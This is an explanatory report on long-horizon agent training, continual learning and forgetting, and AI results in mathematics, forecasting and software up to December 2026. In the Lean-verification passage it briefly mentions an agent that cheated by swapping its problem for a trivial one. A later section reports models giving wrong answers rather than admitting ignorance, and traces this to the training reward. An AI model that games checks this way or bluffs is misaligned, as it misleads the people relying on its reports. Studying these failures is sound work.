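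R = (1 if the agent submits a correct solution, otherwise 0) + 0.25Φ

In one group of eight attempts, two agents submitted an incomplete database, five filled their context windows, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. A reward based only on the final result would have been zero for all eight, so the agent would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. With invented progress scores of 0.2 for six attempts, 0.6 for another and 1 for the last, the advantages would be −0.54, +0.90 and +2.33.

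A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 28% of a set of hard computing and mathematics tasks at least once in five attempts. That was 65% more than before training and as many as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The gain comes from the new tasks and the progress reward together. It is also limited evidence about credit assignment, because the progress made at each step adds up to the final value of Φ, so the reward ranks whole attempts by how far they got without showing which action helped.

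Checkpoints during an attempt can also show whether an agent is still making progress, has stalled or has undone its own work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) cites a method that predicts the reward early, which improved training for coding agents and reduced the resources each attempt needed. But these checks require knowing what good intermediate work looks like, which is easy for a database with a hidden answer key and very hard for the first month of a research project.

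### Replaying decisions and splitting projects

A simulator also lets researchers test whether an action mattered by going back and trying a different one. *SERO* (2026) saves the state of a simulated household or online shop at each step, then restores it to test other continuations.

Zhang proves that a record of what happened can't always replace restoring the environment and trying each action. Suppose an agent clicks "retry" whenever a server is overloaded and "continue" otherwise, and always succeeds, but its log doesn't record the server's load. The log would be the same whether retrying always works and continuing fails on an overloaded server, or continuing always works and retrying fails on a free one. No analysis of the log can therefore show whether retrying helps or hurts. Restoring the server and trying both actions would show this, but nobody can return a customer or a competitor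 to an earlier state.

Splitting a project into parts gives more results for the same money. If a week-long project has 14 half-day parts that a developer can check separately, the month in the table yields 56,000 results instead of 4,000. The parts also supply far more successes, because a policy that completes each part 80% of the time would finish all 14 in only 4.4% of attempts. But parts can pass their own checks and still not fit together, as when a flawless market survey answers the wrong question for the project.

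Sutton wants agents to find the parts themselves. In his design, summarised in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, an agent notices a feature of its world, sets itself the task of producing it, learns a routine for doing so, learns what the routine leads to, and plans with it. A robot might learn to open doors, then plan a route as a series of rooms instead of thousands of motor commands. The summary outlines a research programme and reports no results at that scale.

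None of this evidence comes from training on tasks that last weeks. In a survey, Zhang found 56 methods for assigning credit in language models by the end of July 2026, but still lists extremely long tasks among the open problems.

### What a model with fixed weights can learn

People who spend a month on a project get better at it during that month. Most deployed language models keep the same weights throughout, so they can learn only from the text in their context window.

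| Where the learning goes | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context window, the text the model can currently use | Until the session ends or the window is full | Limited space, and long texts cost more to process |
| Stored notes, which the model can search later | Until someone deletes them | The model has to write down the right things and find them again |
| Weights | Until later training overwrites them | New training can damage other skills |

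Learning in context can be powerful, as AdA showed by quickly discovering hidden rules. But context space is limited, and five of the eight agents with the database ran out of it. In a standard transformer, attention also compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Genewein and colleagues mention newer designs whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

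An agent can keep what it learns for longer by writing notes. If it writes down "the test server rejects files over 10 MB", it doesn't have to rediscover this in later sessions. Genewein and colleagues treat such notes, along with papers, proofs and software tools, as a form of cultural evolution, because anything reusable saves later effort. But notes work better for facts and procedures than for skills. AlphaGo Zero's judgement of a position, for example, depends on millions of weights, and nobody has managed to put all of it into written advice.

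Some methods fall between these categories. The Radical Blog, published by an investment firm, describes "cartridges", modules that a model can load for a particular subject. Cartridges take little compute to use but a lot to train. The blog also describes self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Early results suggest that this preserves old knowledge much better than ordinary fine-tuning does.

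Fixed weights have practical advantages too. Customers use the same model that its developers tested, and nothing it learns from one customer can end up in its answers to another. Developers can still collect new experience and train the next version on it, which is a form of continual learning with months between updates.

### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

Updating the weights after every experience can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at an old task as it learns a new one. This can happen even in a model with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose both weights start at 1. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 2, which the model gets right. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 3. Because x₂ is zero in task B, training on it changes only w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The model now solves B, but its output for A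 has changed from 2 to 4.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would have solved them, but training on B alone did nothing to preserve performance on A. The usual remedy is to keep mixing in old examples. Caltech's *New algorithm enables neural networks to learn continuously* describes a method that instead looks for changes that leave existing behaviour intact. In the two-weight model, that would mean lowering w₂ by as much as w₁ rises.

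Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on for 2,000 pairs. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% at the end, about what a simple linear model achieves. One cause is that some units stop responding to any input and then get no signal to change.

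Their solution, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least useful units during training. It scores a unit by multiplying the average size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an average output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A reset unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network at first. The algorithm then doesn't reset it again for a while, to give it time to become useful. With these resets, the network kept learning new pairs well.

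In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. His claim goes beyond the image experiment, which tested whether a network could keep learning, not whether it remembered the earlier pairs. Resetting only the least useful units may help protect old skills, but that is far from showing that a large language model could learn for years without losing any.

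### Streams of experience

Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn from a continuous stream of experience instead of separate conversations. A tutoring agent could follow a student for years and adapt its teaching, and a science agent could make observations, run simulations and propose experiments over a long period. Such agents could accept short-term losses for a distant goal, whereas rewarding a system only for its next answer doesn't train it to do so.

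"Welcome to the Era of Experience" bases its case for learning from experience over human data partly on history. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, so an agent that only copies human reasoning would inherit its mistakes and have no way to find them.

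This is a strong argument for adding experience but a weaker one for leaving out human data. An agent that starts with Newton's mechanics can still run the experiments that contradict it, and will know which ones to run much sooner than an agent that starts with nothing. The essay itself proposes building on existing foundations, and its main example, AlphaProof, started from human proofs. It also points out that human data and experience overlap. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience.

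AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, but systems for StarCraft II and seven-player Diplomacy needed them. As in Diplomacy, a system trained from scratch would still need some form of human data to learn human conventions, including languages.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since founded companies that take a stronger position than their essay does. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026) calls this Europe's largest seed round in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. The company's investors say its goal is to build a "superlearner". Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* says this system is meant to rediscover language, science and mathematics from its own experience, and Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*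 says it will do so without pretraining.

Ineffable Intelligence has plenty of computing power but no public results. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, noted that the company still had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its Nvidia chips. In *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecast written after September 2026, FutureSearch found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations. It expects the first public result around November 2027, most likely in games or simulated worlds, and gives a 22% chance that none will appear before the end of 2028.

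Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. They start from the "big world hypothesis" that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. For the same reason, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that their algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Their long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, while a single data-centre AI chip can draw several hundred.

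Oak Lab is also too young a company to have shown much, though its founders have done earlier academic work, including continual backpropagation. Others have also made progress on learning from each piece of data once and then discarding it. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) attributes much better recent results to changes such as more careful starting weights and eligibility traces. A trace is a fading record of recent actions. If it fades by 10% per step, an unexpected reward gives an action ten steps earlier 35% of the credit that the latest action gets. After 1,000 steps almost nothing is left, so traces alone don't solve the problem of long projects.

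### Extending the existing recipe

Richard Sutton thinks language models are a dead end because they can't learn on the job. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel summarises Sutton's argument that an agent that learns continually would need no special training phase, which would make the current approach obsolete. Patel disagrees, arguing that language models could be the foundation for learning from experience.

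Sutton also argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This is a fair criticism of a model that only imitates, but it applies less well to one trained with RL and connected to a proof checker. Such systems had made real discoveries by then.

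Genewein and colleagues describe the alternatives without choosing between them. They report a fairly broad consensus that pretraining, fine-tuning and longer thinking are not enough for human-level general intelligence. But they class the most popular additions, such as nearly unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and practice in interactive environments, as evolutions of the existing approach. Large research communities are already working on these additions with the strongest models, so progress may come mostly from adding components. The paper's examples of a true paradigm shift are a completely new architecture and RL-based pretraining, which is close to what Ineffable proposes. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to forecast.

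*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists two routes to superintelligence besides scaling and paradigm shifts: better coordination between agents, and AI that improves AI. Coordination matters for long projects because a group of agents can divide work that would not fit into one context window. But the group still has to work out which agent's contribution led to the result.

The evidence so far favours extending the recipe, because that approach has produced results and the others mostly haven't. This advantage is less decisive than it looks, since developers have spent far more on that approach than on the others. The case for it would weaken considerably if agents with notes and long context stopped improving on projects of several weeks while agents that update their weights kept improving.

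### Experiments take time

However an agent learns, it can't learn from a result before the result exists. If waiting for experiments takes up a share w of a project, and the agent does everything else s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If 80 days of a 100-day project are spent waiting, an agent that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 80.2 days, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. If only 10 days are spent waiting, it finishes in 10.9 days, about nine times faster. Drug development is closer to the first case, and software and mathematics are closer to the second. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug needs real trials however good its design is, and suggest that this may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

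Running experiments in parallel saves time if they don't depend on one another. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand materials in the time it takes to test one, but they can't shorten a series of three trials that each take a year if each design depends on the previous result. Similarly, a million assistants that each follow one person's health for a year can pool their data on a million outcomes, far more than any doctor sees, but they still have to wait a year to learn what happens after a year.

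A better researcher can get by with fewer experiments, and a good simulator can replace some of them. But someone first has to check the simulator against reality, and an agent trained in it will learn to exploit its errors. Genewein and colleagues add that AI research also has this limit, to a lesser degree, because digital researchers must wait for large training runs to finish and for factories to make better chips.

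## What general models had achieved by December 2026

General models had their clearest successes of 2026 in mathematics. Mathematicians seldom have to wait for an experiment, and a careful reader or a proof checker can find a faulty step in an argument.

First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by experts in the relevant fields, provided an early measure in February. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before those experts solved them. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a university department working in the right subjects could conceivably solve many of them in a week. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and, after feedback from experts, judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. It also believed the proof for problem 2 at first, but the organisers' commentary and further analysis showed it was incorrect.

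The model was still in training during the test. It first solved two problems and later solved at least three more, including problem 4 two days after problem 6. Training appears to have improved its ability within days, but part of the gain may have come from extra attempts, since OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising earlier, and for some problems they chose the best of a few proofs.

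### A disproof by a general-purpose model

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Take n points in a plane. How many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n also grows, though very slowly, so the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

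For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. If C were 1, Erdős's formula would give more pairs than n^1.014 until n had over 10³⁰ digits. The arrangements still disprove the conjecture, because it concerned what happens as n grows without limit.

Erdős's construction relies on numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create many more differences of length 1. It then showed that the systems it needed exist, using established tools from algebraic number theory that specialists had not expected to matter for a question about points in a plane. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who co-wrote a companion paper, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether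 the proof had taught people something new about the problem.

OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, built a search procedure around it or aimed it at this problem. Researchers had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The human standard was high. The combinatorialist Noga Alon believes that everyone in the field had thought about the question. The announcement does not include the number of problems the model failed to solve, so its success rate is hard to judge.

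In 2025, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a more specialised system that searches for programs that score well, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have obtained any single result in a few months. AlphaEvolve was therefore fast and broad within mathematics, but it needed a score for partial progress, whereas the unit distance model wrote a proof.

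### Problems that people had named in advance

In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller, acts on the fluid. This was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The prize version of the problem requires the force to be mathematically smooth, according to Quanta Magazine. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

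In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The total is impressive, but a company can choose what it publishes, and the models may have solved only the open problems that happened to be easy for them.

The Millennium problems are better evidence because mathematicians drew up the list in 2000. Six were open at the start of 2026. By early December, AI had solved Navier–Stokes, half of the Yang–Mills problem and, with a mathematician's guidance, the Riemann hypothesis. The table lists what is known about people's contributions to the main results.

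| Result | Produced by | Check | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | General-purpose OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians | Chose the set of problems |
| Yang–Mills existence, October | OpenAI | Proof checker, then five outside experts | Did earlier work that the proof builds on |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude and Levent Alpöge | Lean and several other checkers | Guided the work |
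| VP ≠ VNP, November | Research version of Claude; OpenAI separately | Lean | Helped Claude with presentation |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (disproof), December | Internal OpenAI model | Lean, for one of two proofs | Developed the approach behind the other proof |

The Yang–Mills result shows that the theory describing the carriers of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The other half of the problem, about the smallest mass a particle in the theory can have, was still open in late November. The committee that accepted the proof wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the proof did not properly credit the human work it rests on.

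VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas differ only in their signs for larger tables too, but a 30 × 30 determinant takes roughly 9,000 multiplications, while a standard method for the permanent takes about 30 billion steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

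*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. The proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. A research version of Claude, Anthropic's general model, found the first proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper is 70 pages long, that the Lean version is about 73,000 lines, and that Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, considered the result far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Claude's proof is the strongest case for calling a general model superhuman at proving theorems, because the problem was famous and the disclosed human help was small.

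The disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture owes more to earlier theory. OpenAI's model constructed a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and one such space is enough to disprove the conjecture. One of the two proofs uses "lasagna modules". Morrison (2026), *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, by a mathematician who helped to define these modules, describes that proof as following an existing research programme. Lean has checked the other proof, which uses monopoles. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers also argue that infinitely many such spaces exist, but the checked theorem covers only one.

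### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on a single line, where the real part of s is ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread very evenly. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that number would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

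In the summer of 2026, someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. It failed, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that the work took a day and a half, about 60 subagents (copies of the model that each handle part of a task) and 31 million tokens of output. After an early run failed, staff told Claude to "believe in yourself", which gave it no expert guidance.

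The full proof involved much more guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the account of Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. His timeline begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a more general form of the hypothesis.

They started from Stepanov's proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The proof depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For example, the root 2 has multiplicity three in (x − 2)³. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas in a toy problem, and then found the right setting to do the same for the real problem.

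Claude made the next leap by proposing to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has √X links, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand links. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Alpöge's account supports this description, and Claude's earlier failure with little guidance also fits it. The proof is therefore best described as superhuman work by Alpöge and Claude together. But Marcus's argument doesn't extend to research mathematics in general, since models produced the unit distance and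 VP ≠ VNP proofs with far less help.

The pair also had resources that no ordinary mathematician has. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. That advantage may not last, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a million-dollar run would cost less than $1,000 in five years.

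### A proof that computers can read and people can't

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
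2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The third check guards against the kind of cheating described earlier, where an agent replaced its problem with a trivial one. The checkers also ran on an export of the original files, so any malicious code hidden in those files could not run.

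Mathematicians hope to learn methods from a proof, so correctness alone does not make it useful to them. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill 60,000 pages if written out in ordinary language. Alpöge, who first gave a figure of 250,000 pages and later called it a joke, suspects that most of the material is unnecessary. Lean accepts a valid proof however rambling it is, so rewarding a model only for passing Lean does not train it to be brief.

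People can't read the AI proof, but they may be able to read a human one produced at almost the same time. Alessandro Maria Masullo has spent over a decade on a different approach without AI, and his draft is under 1,000 pages. He says it is unfinished and has problems, which he would still have to repair.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known, which may take months. In September 2026, AI systems nevertheless took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

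That result compares individual entrants, whereas Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares teams, each combining ten forecasters, on questions from May to August. The professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The spring 2026 round was similarly close, but a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. The bots had therefore caught up with a panel of professionals, which is harder to beat than any one of its members, but had not clearly passed it.

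A model with good average scores can still make bad mistakes. Mowshowitz mentions a forecast in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within 40 days, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If the event happens, a 0.05% forecast loses about 11 times as many points under a logarithmic score as a 50% forecast. Claude later recognised that it should have taken the question itself as a hint. People did not foresee the result either. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

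Persuasion has no correct answer, but researchers can measure what people do after a conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more convincing because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

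### Software and AI research

Programs are easier to check than forecasts, but the most striking software results lack a direct comparison with people. In the translation mentioned in the first section, AI converted Bun, a 500,000-line tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues also report that AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give a local user extra privileges. It confirmed the flaws and drafted patches without human direction. No individual could match the scale and speed of this work, but it does not show that AI designs software better than the best engineers do.

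Leading models also fail many difficult computing tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, for example, failed most of those in Hu and colleagues' test, even with five attempts at each.

AI research is harder to score because it includes deciding what to try. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may apply the same standard as Claude for what counts as leading a project. The estimate measures how much work the company delegates to Claude, which it might do because Claude is better than the staff or because Claude is cheaper and good enough.

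### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Factual questions have answer keys, so they are among the easiest tasks to check. Leading models still differ greatly in whether they admit not knowing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on questions it fails to answer correctly. It published these figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (both 2026):

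| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answer instead of declining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |

The reward used in training could produce such differences. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing with a chance q of being right earns q − (1 − q)c on average, so it pays only when

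q > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. The companies do not publish enough about their training to show whether this explains the table. But the calculation shows that training with an accurate answer key can still teach a model to guess when it is unsure.

### Does ease of checking predict where models lead?

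Mathematics fits Wei's "verifier's law" well, because the most famous problems were solved where software can check a proof line by line. The unit distance proof fits slightly less well, since people had to check it and OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. But a model can learn careful reasoning from other checkable tasks and then apply it to an informal proof. Software development also partly fits the law.

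AI beat people who argue for a living at persuasion, which at first seems to fit the law badly because readers can't agree on the best argument for a policy. But anyone can score persuasion within minutes by asking listeners for their opinion before and after a conversation. Models may also be good at persuasion without much practice against a reward, because it draws heavily on what imitation provides, such as a wide knowledge of facts and arguments.

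Forecasts on new questions take time to check, but developers can also test a model on past events if they keep later information out of its training data and search results. This gives them thousands of scored forecasts without the wait, which may be why forecasting bots improved so quickly.

Chess is a more serious exception for general models. Its results are trivial to check, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the one general model described earlier, played far worse than specialised engines. That model is old and newer ones may well play better, but its weak play still shows that easily checked results do not help a model until developers train it on the task. Developers have little reason to train a general model to play chess when a free program plays better.

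Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This answers the objection that AI solves only easy problems, but only for mathematics. The skill may not carry over to other tasks, and Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Weddings, like company strategies, are hard to practise because a model cannot repeat the same one many times to learn from it.
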